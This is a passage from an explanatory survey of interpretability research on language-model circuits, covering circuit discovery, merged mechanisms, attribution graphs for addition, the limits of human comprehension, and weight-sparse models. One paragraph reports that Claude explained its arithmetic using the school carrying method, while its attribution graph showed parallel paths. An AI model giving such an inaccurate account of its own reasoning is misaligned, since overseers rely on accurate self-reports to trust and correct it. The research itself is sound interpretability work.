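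In GPT-2 small, both clusters use the same name mover head, but it receives very different signals in each. In the sentence about Jack and Kelly, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover attends to that name because of the mark. This can't work when the recipient's name comes first, so the head then relies on more general cues about repeated and parallel structure. A union of heads would hide this difference, because the name mover is in both circuits.

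Franco and colleagues found something similar with indirect-object prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model mGPT reused components across the languages, but many of the signals were specific to one language. The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the clusters because a language model wrote and scored them, and Franco and colleagues call these descriptions suggestive. They count two circuits as sharing an edge only if the signal uses the same direction in both, which makes the circuits look more different than a comparison of ordinary edges would.

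### When one circuit contains two mechanisms

A single faithful circuit doesn't show that the model uses a single mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) demonstrated this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and recalling which object the prompt had placed in which box. They used EAP-IG to find circuits made up of the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition, so neither explained the other task.

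They then ran the same search on an equal mixture of the two tasks. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on the box task, where the box circuit had scored 0.60. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither, so it was close to a partial union of the two. It may have performed well on both tasks because 5% of this model is roughly 80,000 edges, which leaves room for the most important edges of each. A smaller circuit might not have had room for both sets.

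Rai and colleagues next looked for separate mechanisms within a task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the kind of words, and found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts. They then tested it on 200 held-out prompts from each related variant. A circuit failed to transfer if it fell short of the other variant's own circuit by more than the sampling error of the tests. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs:

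| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect the box task, which supplies 101 of the pairs. Many of its variants differ only in the position of the object the prompt asks about. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. When only one circuit transfers, its mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap.

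The overlap between two circuits' edges was a poor guide to whether they transferred. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred.

Rai and colleagues group the prompts before searching for circuits, to avoid merging mechanisms. They score every edge on each prompt and record which edges make up 99% of the total score. They use standard statistical methods to compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt and sort the prompts into clusters. They then run an ordinary circuit search on each cluster. On a GPT-2 dataset that mixed indirect-object prompts with repeated-sequence prompts, the method produced seven clusters, each with prompts from only one task. When they divided the prompts at random as a control, the resulting circuits worked on both tasks.

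Grouping is less reliable within a task. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the clusters largely separated the two variants. In four of the seven, the clusters' circuits also clearly worked on different variants, and in a fifth the pattern was weaker. For the other pairs, the circuits were often no more distinct than those from random groups. The method also tended to produce too many clusters, so within tasks Rai and colleagues set the number to match the variants they had written. Researchers can use the method to get an idea of which prompts belong together, but they can't yet use it to determine how many mechanisms a task involves.

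### Different words in the same sentence

Copying experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that circuits can also look different and do the same thing. The experiments vary only how common the words are. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again, after which the model should produce the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, which the researchers matched for word length, or from a mixture that reflects how often words occur in real text. The researchers ran three searches for each combination of these five conditions and five models, which produced 75 circuits.

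The circuits appear to specialize when compared by their edges. Of the edges that ACDC ever selected for each model, 65.5% occurred in all five conditions in Pythia-70m, but only 15.4% did in Pythia-1.4b. From these figures alone, a researcher could conclude that larger models have separate machinery for rare and common words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the edges that ACDC had selected in only one condition were specialized for that condition. The model got every answer wrong when it used these edges alone. In Pythia-1.4b, adding them to the edges shared by all five conditions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the words they came from and by 73 points on the other words, so they were useful for both. Adding an equal number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point.

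The strict intersection understates what the circuits have in common. In Pythia-1.4b, a circuit made only of the edges found in all five conditions gets about one answer in eight right. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Different sets of extra edges can therefore complete the intersection, which is expected if the model has backup routes and each search keeps some of them. The union would then include every route that any search kept, and the intersection would leave out any route that even one search missed.

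In another experiment, which didn't depend on the circuits, the researchers ran the full model on one prompt and replaced its internal state at the last position with the state from a prompt in another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

To check that such tests can detect real differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules, with a token at the start of the prompt indicating which one applied. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. In six models, disabling different groups of components confirmed that the rules used separate mechanisms. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule overlapped with a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for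 circuits from different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The results were similar for subject–verb agreement. Edges found in most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, and edges from one frequency band helped with the others. This is consistent with the finding that agreement circuits depend on the template, because all the prompts here had the same structure. Varying word frequency broadens a task only slightly. The tests also treat all token positions alike, so they could miss a difference in the positions at which the model uses an edge.

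The copying circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer word-frequency bands got 92% of answers right on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands got 72% right on rare words. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits, which probably explains the gap.

### When a larger union means more mechanisms

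Combining the circuits from two searches produces a larger circuit even when both searches use the same kind of prompt. In Pythia-1.4b, the average circuit has about 2,260 edges, and the circuits from two searches on the same frequency band have a Jaccard index of 0.385. If both circuits are of average size, they share about 1,260 edges and their union has about 3,260. For two different bands, the index is 0.366 and the union has about 3,310 edges. Combining two circuits therefore adds about 1,000 edges when the task stays the same, and using words from a different band adds only about 50 more.

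Searching twice on one template gives a baseline for comparing templates. If the union of the circuits found on two templates is no larger than the union from two searches on one template, the extra edges are not evidence of a second mechanism. If it is much larger, as it would be for the two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small, something in the prompts is affecting the search. Even then, the model might have two equivalent routes, with each template leading the search to a different one.

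Transfer tests can help settle this. If a circuit found on one template works equally well on the other, the remaining edges in the union are not needed. A failure is harder to interpret, because the search might have missed some useful edges. Rai and colleagues allowed for sampling error in their test prompts, but not for variation between repeated searches. In the copying experiments, circuits from repeated searches did about equally well on each other's prompts, so this variation is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.93 to 0.27, though it could explain some of the smaller failures. The evidence for the agreement and indirect-object families above is mainly differences in structure, so transfer tests between them would be informative.

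### Consistent across examples, specific to the task

Li and Subramani propose two checks for circuits that cover varied prompts. A circuit is consistent if most of the same nodes matter from one example to the next, and specific if it matters more for its own task than for others. Their six tasks include addition, indirect objects and two sets of school science questions, which are closer to ordinary use than a sentence template. They find a circuit for each of 1,000 examples, usually by taking the top-scoring 10% of the model's nodes, and then form the task circuit from the nodes that appear in at least half of these per-prompt circuits. They measure consistency as the average share of a per-prompt circuit that is also in the task circuit.

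With heads and MLP blocks as nodes and EAP-IG as the search method, the median was 88.6%. The intersection of the circuits for all 1,000 examples made up 38.5% of each per-prompt circuit on average. With single neurons as nodes, the median was 3.9%, and almost no neuron appeared in 85% of the examples. A broad task may therefore look like one stable circuit or a different circuit for each prompt, depending on the size of the nodes.

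Circuits made of neurons were more specific to their task than circuits made of heads and MLP blocks. Removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's, while for heads and MLP blocks the gap was only 0.7 percentage points. One reason for the small gap is that MLP blocks make up at least 93.5% of these circuits in the Gemma models. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit containing a tenth of its nodes has 23 nodes. If 21 of those are MLP blocks, any two such circuits must share at least 16 of them, whatever the tasks, so high consistency is not evidence of a mechanism for the task.

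The search method also matters. With RelP instead of EAP-IG, the gap for heads and MLP blocks was 5.4 percentage points. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped less (Jaccard index 0.23) than the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks (0.56). Using features as nodes may not solve these problems, since Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that feature circuits don't recover both properties.

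There is less evidence on longer tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues of how Llama-2 7B reasons in steps before answering. The model used the same attention heads to make decisions, copy and reason inductively, and the heads identified for induction alone kept over 90% accuracy on all of these subtasks. A task with more steps therefore doesn't necessarily need new heads for each step. But several parallel paths produced the answer, drawing separately on the question, the solved examples and the model's own reasoning. If each of these paths is enough by itself, a full account of the model would be larger than the smallest circuit that works.

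### From one addition to all of them

Addition shows how quickly a graph of features can grow. Ameisen and colleagues traced how their 18-layer model works out 36 + 59. One path estimates the sum. Another determines that the last digit is 5, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Together they lead to 95, and the main steps fit in one diagram. Other sums use other features, and two-digit addition as a whole involves 2,931 of them, which form up to 4.3 million pairs.

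Much of this growth could come from repeating the same kind of step. A model with one feature for every pair of last digits would need 55 features, even if order didn't matter. These features would resemble the entries of an addition table, and a person who understood the principle wouldn't need to study each one. A union of graphs lists all the features but doesn't show that they follow the same principle.

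Researchers can try to read the connections directly from the transcoder's weights instead of combining graphs from many prompts. A direct connection at one token position has edge weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$, and only the activation $a_s$ changes with the prompt. In principle, a single table of the $w_{s\to t}$ values therefore describes the connections between features for all inputs.

The difficulty is interference, the useless weight that superposition creates between most pairs of features. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, the overlap between two random directions is typically about 0.03. A feature that could read from a million earlier ones would, by chance, have an overlap larger than 0.1, positive or negative, with about 1,600 of them. A useful connection with a weight of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from these. On a single prompt, perhaps 88 of the earlier features are active at that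 position, and on average only 0.14 of them would overlap that much by chance. Most interference is harmless because the two features are never active together, but the weights alone don't show which pairs those are.

Looking only at features that are active during addition makes the problem smaller. In the same imaginary space, a feature would have at most about five chance overlaps above 0.1 with the other 2,930. Ameisen and colleagues also adjust each weight by how active the source tends to be when the target is active:

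$$w_{s\to t}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. If two features are never active together, the result is 0, no matter how large the weight between them is. But the adjusted weights depend on the choice of text, so they are no longer fully independent of the prompts. They also miss suppression. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the formula gives 0 even though the connection matters.

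## What it takes for a person to understand a circuit

Two-digit addition involves 2,931 features in the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied. We can't tell from that count whether a person can understand how the model adds, because the answer depends on what the person should be able to do afterwards. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue that researchers can't measure interpretability directly and can only measure what people manage to do with a model, such as predicting its output or noticing its mistakes. In their view, people's behaviour, rather than the modeller's intuition, should determine what counts as interpretable.

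For a circuit, at least five abilities are worth telling apart. The examples here refer to a circuit that adds 36 and 59.

| What a person can do | Example |
|---|---|
| Name the parts | Say that a certain feature is active when a number ending in 6 meets one ending in 9 |
| Retell the steps | Explain how a rough estimate and a last digit combine into 95 |
| Predict the output on new inputs | Say what the model will answer to 47 + 38 |
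| Predict the effect of an intervention | Say what the model will answer if someone suppresses the features for the final 6 |
| Find inputs on which the model fails | Name a sum that the model gets wrong |

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton introduced a related set of distinctions in 2016. As *Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values* (2022) summarizes them, a model can be transparent as a whole (simulatability), in its individual components (decomposability) or in its training algorithm (algorithmic transparency). A model is simulatable if a person can work through its calculations from input to prediction in a reasonable time. Nobody could do this for an entire language model, but someone might be able to do it for a small circuit.

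### Labels without predictions

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found similar paths for the estimate and the last digit. On the estimate path, features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92.

Someone who has a correct label for every node in this circuit but knows nothing about the edges can't yet explain how it works. They know that one feature stands for "the sum is near 92" and another for "the sum ends in 5", but not whether the model uses one to compute the other. So they can't say what would happen to the estimate if the last-digit features were missing. They also can't say much about 47 + 38, because that sum needs a feature for 7 and 8 that isn't in the graph.

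With the edges, the same person can retell the steps and start to guess at a rule. Perhaps the model chooses the number closest to its estimate that has the right last digit. For an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, that is 95, since 85 is further away. If the estimate had been 89, the rule would give 85. So if the rule is right, the model will be wrong by 10 whenever its estimate is off by more than 5. To find such a sum, the person would need to know which sums the model estimates that badly, and the graph for 36 + 59 doesn't show this. The rule may also be too simple, because Ameisen and colleagues found a further path of intermediate precision.

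A fluent retelling can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had reached 95, its answer described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, but the attribution graph shows parallel paths instead. A person who believed the school version would still correctly predict the model's answer to every sum it gets right, as would anyone who can add and has never seen the circuit. Predicting outputs is therefore a weak test of understanding when the person already knows how to do the task.

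Interventions can distinguish between the two accounts. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. It seems to have added 9 to itself, which gives a last digit of 8, while the other paths preserved the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such number patterns. The example shows that even people who can name the parts and retell the steps may be unable to predict what an intervention will do.

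Predictions are more often right when they are less exact. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes has features for a rhyming word active before it begins a line of verse. When they injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" before the line began in 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. In another experiment, they replaced features for antonyms with features for synonyms, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever of three languages the prompt used. The graph had led them to the right kind of effect but not to its size, since the swap worked only at about four times the features' natural strength.

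Ameisen and colleagues call their validation very coarse. They usually perturb several features at once, check only the direction of the effect, and choose the layers where it is largest. In a finer test, they made the same change in the original model and in the substitute that the graph describes. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the mismatch grew significantly over further layers. Someone who understood the graph perfectly would therefore still make mistakes about effects several layers later in the original model.

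Knowledge of a circuit can suggest where a model will fail. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, which could cause an error when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact in question. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that this explains a real case in which the model answered incorrectly when asked to name a paper by a particular author. But they think it very likely that their method would miss computations that matter for safety, so finding no sign of a failure in a graph is only modest evidence that there is none.

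### Memory and the length of explanations

The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. In 2001, Nelson Cowan put the limit at about four when people can't rehearse or regroup the items. The acronym graph that Ameisen and colleagues pruned with their default settings has 55 nodes, far more than either limit.

An item can contain a lot, though. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Similarly, a reader can remember the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit as seven classes. Such chunks help only readers who already know them. The limits also apply only to what people can remember without aids. With a diagram on the screen, a researcher can spend a week studying a circuit that has more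 parts than they can relate to each other at once.

Lage and colleagues measured how hard it is for people to use an explanation that they can keep looking at. The explanations were sets of if-then rules about which meals or medicines suited various aliens, a subject nobody knew anything about beforehand. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check a given one, or say whether changing one observation would change whether the recommendation was right. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and kept 367, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions.

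Each extra line added about one second to the time participants needed to answer correctly, and each new concept added about six. Repeating a condition in several rules had no significant effect. Surprisingly, participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled a concept out in place than when they referred to it by a name defined elsewhere. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed. But in all six experiments, participants were less accurate when they had to judge the effect of a change than when they had to predict a recommendation.

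If these results apply to circuits, six heads that do the same job should be much easier to understand than six heads with different jobs, even though the node count is the same. The measured times don't apply to circuits, because the rule sets had at most ten lines and a participant could look for the one line that applied, whereas the nodes of a circuit act together. Participants also received a definition of every concept, while circuit researchers have to find out what each node does. A shorter explanation isn't always better, either. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable, and a study in which more complete explanations helped people form an accurate picture of a recommendation system.

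Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested how people cope with more features, which in their study are facts about an apartment, such as its floor area. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices, usually with the help of a linear model, whose prediction is a weighted sum that a person can calculate by hand. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants saw its weights. The predictions were the same for everyone who saw them.

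The first experiment had 1,250 participants, of whom 998 had a model to work with. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what the model would predict (p < 0.001). Those who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even people who saw no weights. An experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same results. The researchers had not planned the analysis that produced the finding about the eight weights, but the finding appeared in both experiments.

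Seeing the weights did not help people notice mistakes. The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. Participants who saw the weights stayed closer to this bad prediction than those who didn't. The difference nearly disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out the odd layout, which suggests that the weights had overloaded people's attention. A display that helps people predict a model's output can therefore make them worse at spotting its errors.

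These participants were laypeople who spent a short time on the task, so the point at which they became overloaded doesn't apply to trained circuit researchers. But a sum of eight terms is far simpler than almost any published circuit. The result is a reason to test whether showing someone more of a circuit helps them.

### Reading large diagrams

A circuit is also a diagram that someone has to read, and researchers have seldom tested how large such a diagram can get before people can no longer read it. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of user studies on network diagrams, found that most experiments use only sizes that the experimenters already assume are readable.

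Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) went beyond that range in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*. They asked 22 people with a background in computer science to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes in 42 diagrams of 25 to 175 nodes. Participants failed in more than half of the trials once a diagram had 50 nodes with six edges per node, or more than 100 nodes with two edges per node. Brain activity and other physical signs of effort rose with difficulty up to a point and then fell, probably because participants had given up.

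Many circuits are far denser than these diagrams. Yoghourdjian and colleagues stopped at six edges per node because denser diagrams were unreadable in their pilot studies, but the edge-pruned circuit that Arora and colleagues found for subject–verb agreement has roughly 100 edges per node. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a weight-sparse model has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which is well within the readable range.

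Circuit diagrams have some advantages over the diagrams in the experiment by Yoghourdjian and colleagues. They run from input to output, their nodes have labels, and their edges have weights, so a reader can start with the strongest. Researchers can also explore them interactively, whereas the participants saw a fixed image. Their paths can also be short. For the analogy about Copenhagen, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues reason that shorter paths are easier to understand because the reader has fewer links to interpret. But in the experiment, properties of the whole diagram, such as its size and the number of crossing lines, generally affected difficulty more than the length or straightness of the path did, so a short path may still be hard to find in a crowded graph.

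Showing a graph as a table, with a row and a column for every node, avoids the crossing lines of a diagram. Yoghourdjian and colleagues describe an earlier study of graphs with up to 100 nodes and 3,600 edges, in which such tables worked better than diagrams for many tasks, but not for following a path. Following paths is a large part of what circuit researchers do, but it is only a first step towards understanding, because a path shows that one node can influence another but not what the influence means.

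### Checking a circuit piece by piece

A person who can't take in a whole circuit at once may still be able to check each part of it. Philosophers of mathematics have argued over whether that is enough. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases, which a computer checked.

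Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this result changed the concept of proof. Until then, proofs had been surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could read through and verify them. Nobody had done this for the computer's part, so in his view the theorem rested partly on empirical evidence that the machine had worked correctly.

Several philosophers and mathematicians disagreed the following year. Paul Teller replied that surveyability matters for checking whether something is a proof but isn't part of what makes it one. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that mathematicians had long relied on calculations they took on trust. Edward Swart thought that people were more likely than computers to make mistakes in a long list of cases. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of the proof that a program could check from start to finish, so readers mainly had to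 trust a small piece of software.

In 2006, O. Bradley Bassler distinguished local surveyability, where a reader can follow each step of an argument, from global surveyability, where the reader can grasp the argument as a whole. Limits on memory and on reading diagrams mainly make a circuit harder to grasp as a whole. Checking it step by step is limited by time. If testing an edge took ten minutes, 1,000 edges would take about four working weeks, and 100,000 edges about eight years.

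But checking parts separately achieves less for a circuit than for a proof. If every step of a proof is valid, so is the conclusion, but in an attribution graph each edge can be roughly right while the errors add up over several layers. Parts can also depend on each other in ways that separate tests miss. For example, a backup head in GPT-2 small seems unimportant until someone disables the heads it replaces. Gonthier's solution won't work either, at least while labels are in ordinary words, because a program can't prove that "near 92" correctly describes a feature.

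Teller's reply also applies to circuits. Whether a circuit is faithful doesn't depend on whether anyone can survey it, and a researcher can test a circuit of any size by running it. Checking a circuit piece by piece can add confidence in the explanation of its parts, but a person with that confidence might still need to go back through hundreds of parts to answer a new question about the model. Some mathematicians had a similar complaint about the four-colour proof, which convinced them that the theorem was true without giving them a sense of why.

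### Effort and mistakes in practice

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the rate is hard to quantify. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call the model's massive complexity their most consistent finding and suspect that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe its mechanisms faithfully. Ameisen and colleagues write that even pruned graphs take considerable time and effort to understand, and that their published accounts simplify even the limited understanding the graphs provide.

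Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Experiments to validate that picture can take longer. If unsuccessful prompts take as long to read, each success takes four to eight hours before validation, which is comparable to the researcher-day that Gao and colleagues spent on each circuit in their weight-sparse models. These estimates come from the people who developed the method, and new users would first need time to learn the interface.

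Anthropic said that understanding a circuit takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words, and noted that the reasoning of modern models can run to thousands of words. An attribution graph explains a single output token. At one to two hours per graph, a response of 1,000 tokens would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or about half a working year to a full one. This assumes that nothing learned from one graph helps with the next.

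Understanding one circuit would only partly help a person understand a related one. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and grouped 27 of the features as multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. Someone who had studied only the English graph would recognize the general plan of the French one but would still find unfamiliar nodes.

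Researchers also mislabel nodes. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the texts on which one addition feature is active and concluded that it stands for sums ending in 5. In fact, it detects when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. They could correct the label because addition can be checked unusually thoroughly. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active.

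Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5, and in 200 of those one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Both labels fit these 200. On the other 800, such as 37 + 58, the wrong label predicts that the feature is active, but it isn't. Reading examples wasn't enough to rule out the wrong label because a researcher who looks only at examples on which the feature is active never sees these 800 sums.

The correct label was also useful outside simple sums. Lindsey and colleagues found that the same feature is active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of volume 36. The model seems to calculate the year by adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded, which ends in 9. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the label is correct.

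People can't check most features this thoroughly, because nobody can list every input that might activate them. Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling errors to be much worse for dozens of slightly different features related to refusing requests. They also say their interpretations are usually too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active.

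## Whether sparsity makes a circuit understandable

One can write the case for small circuits as an argument:

1. A faithful circuit contains what matters for the behaviour.
2. A sparse circuit has few parts.
3. People can understand a few parts.
4. Therefore, people can understand a circuit that is both sparse and faithful.

A circuit can pass a faithfulness test on some prompts without working the way the model does. Whether it has few parts depends on what one counts as a part, and having few parts helps only if a person can understand each of them.

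"Sparse" has several meanings. A circuit is sparse if it is a small part of the model's graph. A model is weight-sparse if most of its weights are zero, and activation-sparse if few of its neurons are active on any one token. Weight-sparse models give the most direct test of the argument, because Gao and colleagues trained such models to have small circuits and then tried to understand some of those circuits.

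### Training a model to have small circuits

In a dense model, where nearly all weights are nonzero, each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding Neural Networks Through Sparse Circuits* (2025) describes a bet that a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections, would be easier to understand.

Gao and colleagues trained models similar to GPT-2, usually with 8 layers, on Python code written by other OpenAI models. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. The models started dense, and the share of nonzero weights fell gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. They also limited activations, so that about a quarter of the values at each node location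 were nonzero.

The nodes in these models are much smaller than attention heads or MLP blocks. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or a place where a component reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. A neuron that reads one entry of the stream and writes to another therefore counts as three nodes and two edges.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, the right continuation depends on whether a variable is a set, which calls for `.add`, or a string, which calls for `+=`. For each task, they trained a mask to find the fewest nodes that reach a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation. They fixed all other nodes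 at their average activity over the training text.

On average, circuits in a weight-sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits in a dense model that predicts code equally well. The ratio was similar at every target loss tested. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### Reading three of the circuits

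The 16-fold figure covers 20 tasks, but the evidence that people can understand the circuits comes from three, which Gao and colleagues chose because they looked simple. Each task took one researcher about a day, including time spent removing nodes that pruning had failed to remove and running patching experiments to check the labels.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to decide where to attend and the second to decide what to copy. If $d_k$ is the value of the quote detector at token $k$, $c_k$ the value of the quote-type neuron, and $q$ a constant, the head writes

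$$\sum_k \frac{e^{q d_k}}{\sum_j e^{q d_j}}\,c_k$$

at the last token. Suppose $qd_k$ is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at ten other tokens. The opening mark then receives $e^5/(e^5+10)$ of the attention, or 94%. If $c_k$ is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head writes 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines which mark the model produces.

A person who has followed this can predict what the model will do with a new string and what will happen if someone flips the sign of the quote-type neuron. Some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning across all the training text, but others also respond to unrelated things.

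The bracket circuit is better evidence of understanding, because it led to predictions that nobody could have made by just knowing the task. The model has to close a list with `]` or, if the list is inside another list, with `]]`. In the simplified form that Gao and colleagues draw, the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. One channel is active on every opening bracket. An attention head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, so it writes the average of that channel:

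$$m=\frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

A second head compares the result with a fixed threshold and promotes `]]` if the result is higher.

Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the average also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens averages 0.1, and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But if the nested list has 20 tokens and still only two opening brackets, the average falls to 0.1 and the model should wrongly produce `]`. An unmatched opening bracket in a code comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake, because it raises the average to 0.2.

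Gao and colleagues found both failures in the full model as well as in the pruned circuit. On long lists, the errors varied with the size of the averaged signal. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, so the weakness is not unique to models with sparse weights. Finding inputs that make a model fail is among the most demanding uses of a circuit, and this is one of the few published cases where researchers did it by reasoning from the circuit's parts.

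Gao and colleagues left a lot out of the drawing. They removed a later attention layer and an MLP layer that seemed to repeat or amplify the same signal, and rescaled the remaining nodes to compensate. To test this, they replaced the signal from each removed part with a simple linear function. This recovered about 80% of the loss that deleting the part would cause, so most, but not quite all, of what they left out was redundant.

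They only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it. When the name comes up again, a second head uses the copy to find that place and retrieve the type.

Gao and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually find circuits by reading a model's weights, without starting from a task. They therefore counted how many edges connect the parts of each circuit to the whole model:

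| Circuit | Main parts | Edges to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Bracket depth | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 from parts left out of the drawing |
| Type of a variable | 7 attention channels | 100 |

They are optimistic about reading the string circuit this way but expect the other two to be difficult. The bracket circuit has the fewest edges in its drawing but by far the most in the model, so a diagram's size is weak evidence of how hard the circuit was to isolate.

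### Fewer edges without fewer parts

The figure of 16 is a ratio of edge counts, and a circuit can have fewer edges without having fewer nodes for a reader to learn. A dense circuit in which 40 entries of the residual stream feed 40 neurons has 1,600 edges, because every weight is nonzero. A dense circuit with 10 entries and 10 neurons has 16 times fewer edges (100) but only 4 times fewer nodes (20). A sparse circuit with all 80 nodes would also have 100 edges if 15 out of every 16 weights were zero. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to trace, but a reader of this sparse circuit would still have 80 nodes to label.

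Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found a real case of this in transformers that classify images. He removed 70% or 90% of their weights after training, then retrained them to recover accuracy. For each model, he looked for the smallest set of nodes that reproduces its decision about one class of image, such as alligators. The circuits in the pruned models had about a third and a ninth as many weights as those in the dense model, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model. They had slightly more nodes. The dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its 74,160 nodes on average, and those in the main pruned models needed another 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points to be equally faithful.

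These results don't contradict those of Gao and colleagues, whose models are far sparser and learn under the constraint for most of their training. A model with few connections from early in training may learn a different solution from one that loses them at the end. But Zhang's experiment shows that zeros in the weights alone are not enough to make a circuit understandable.

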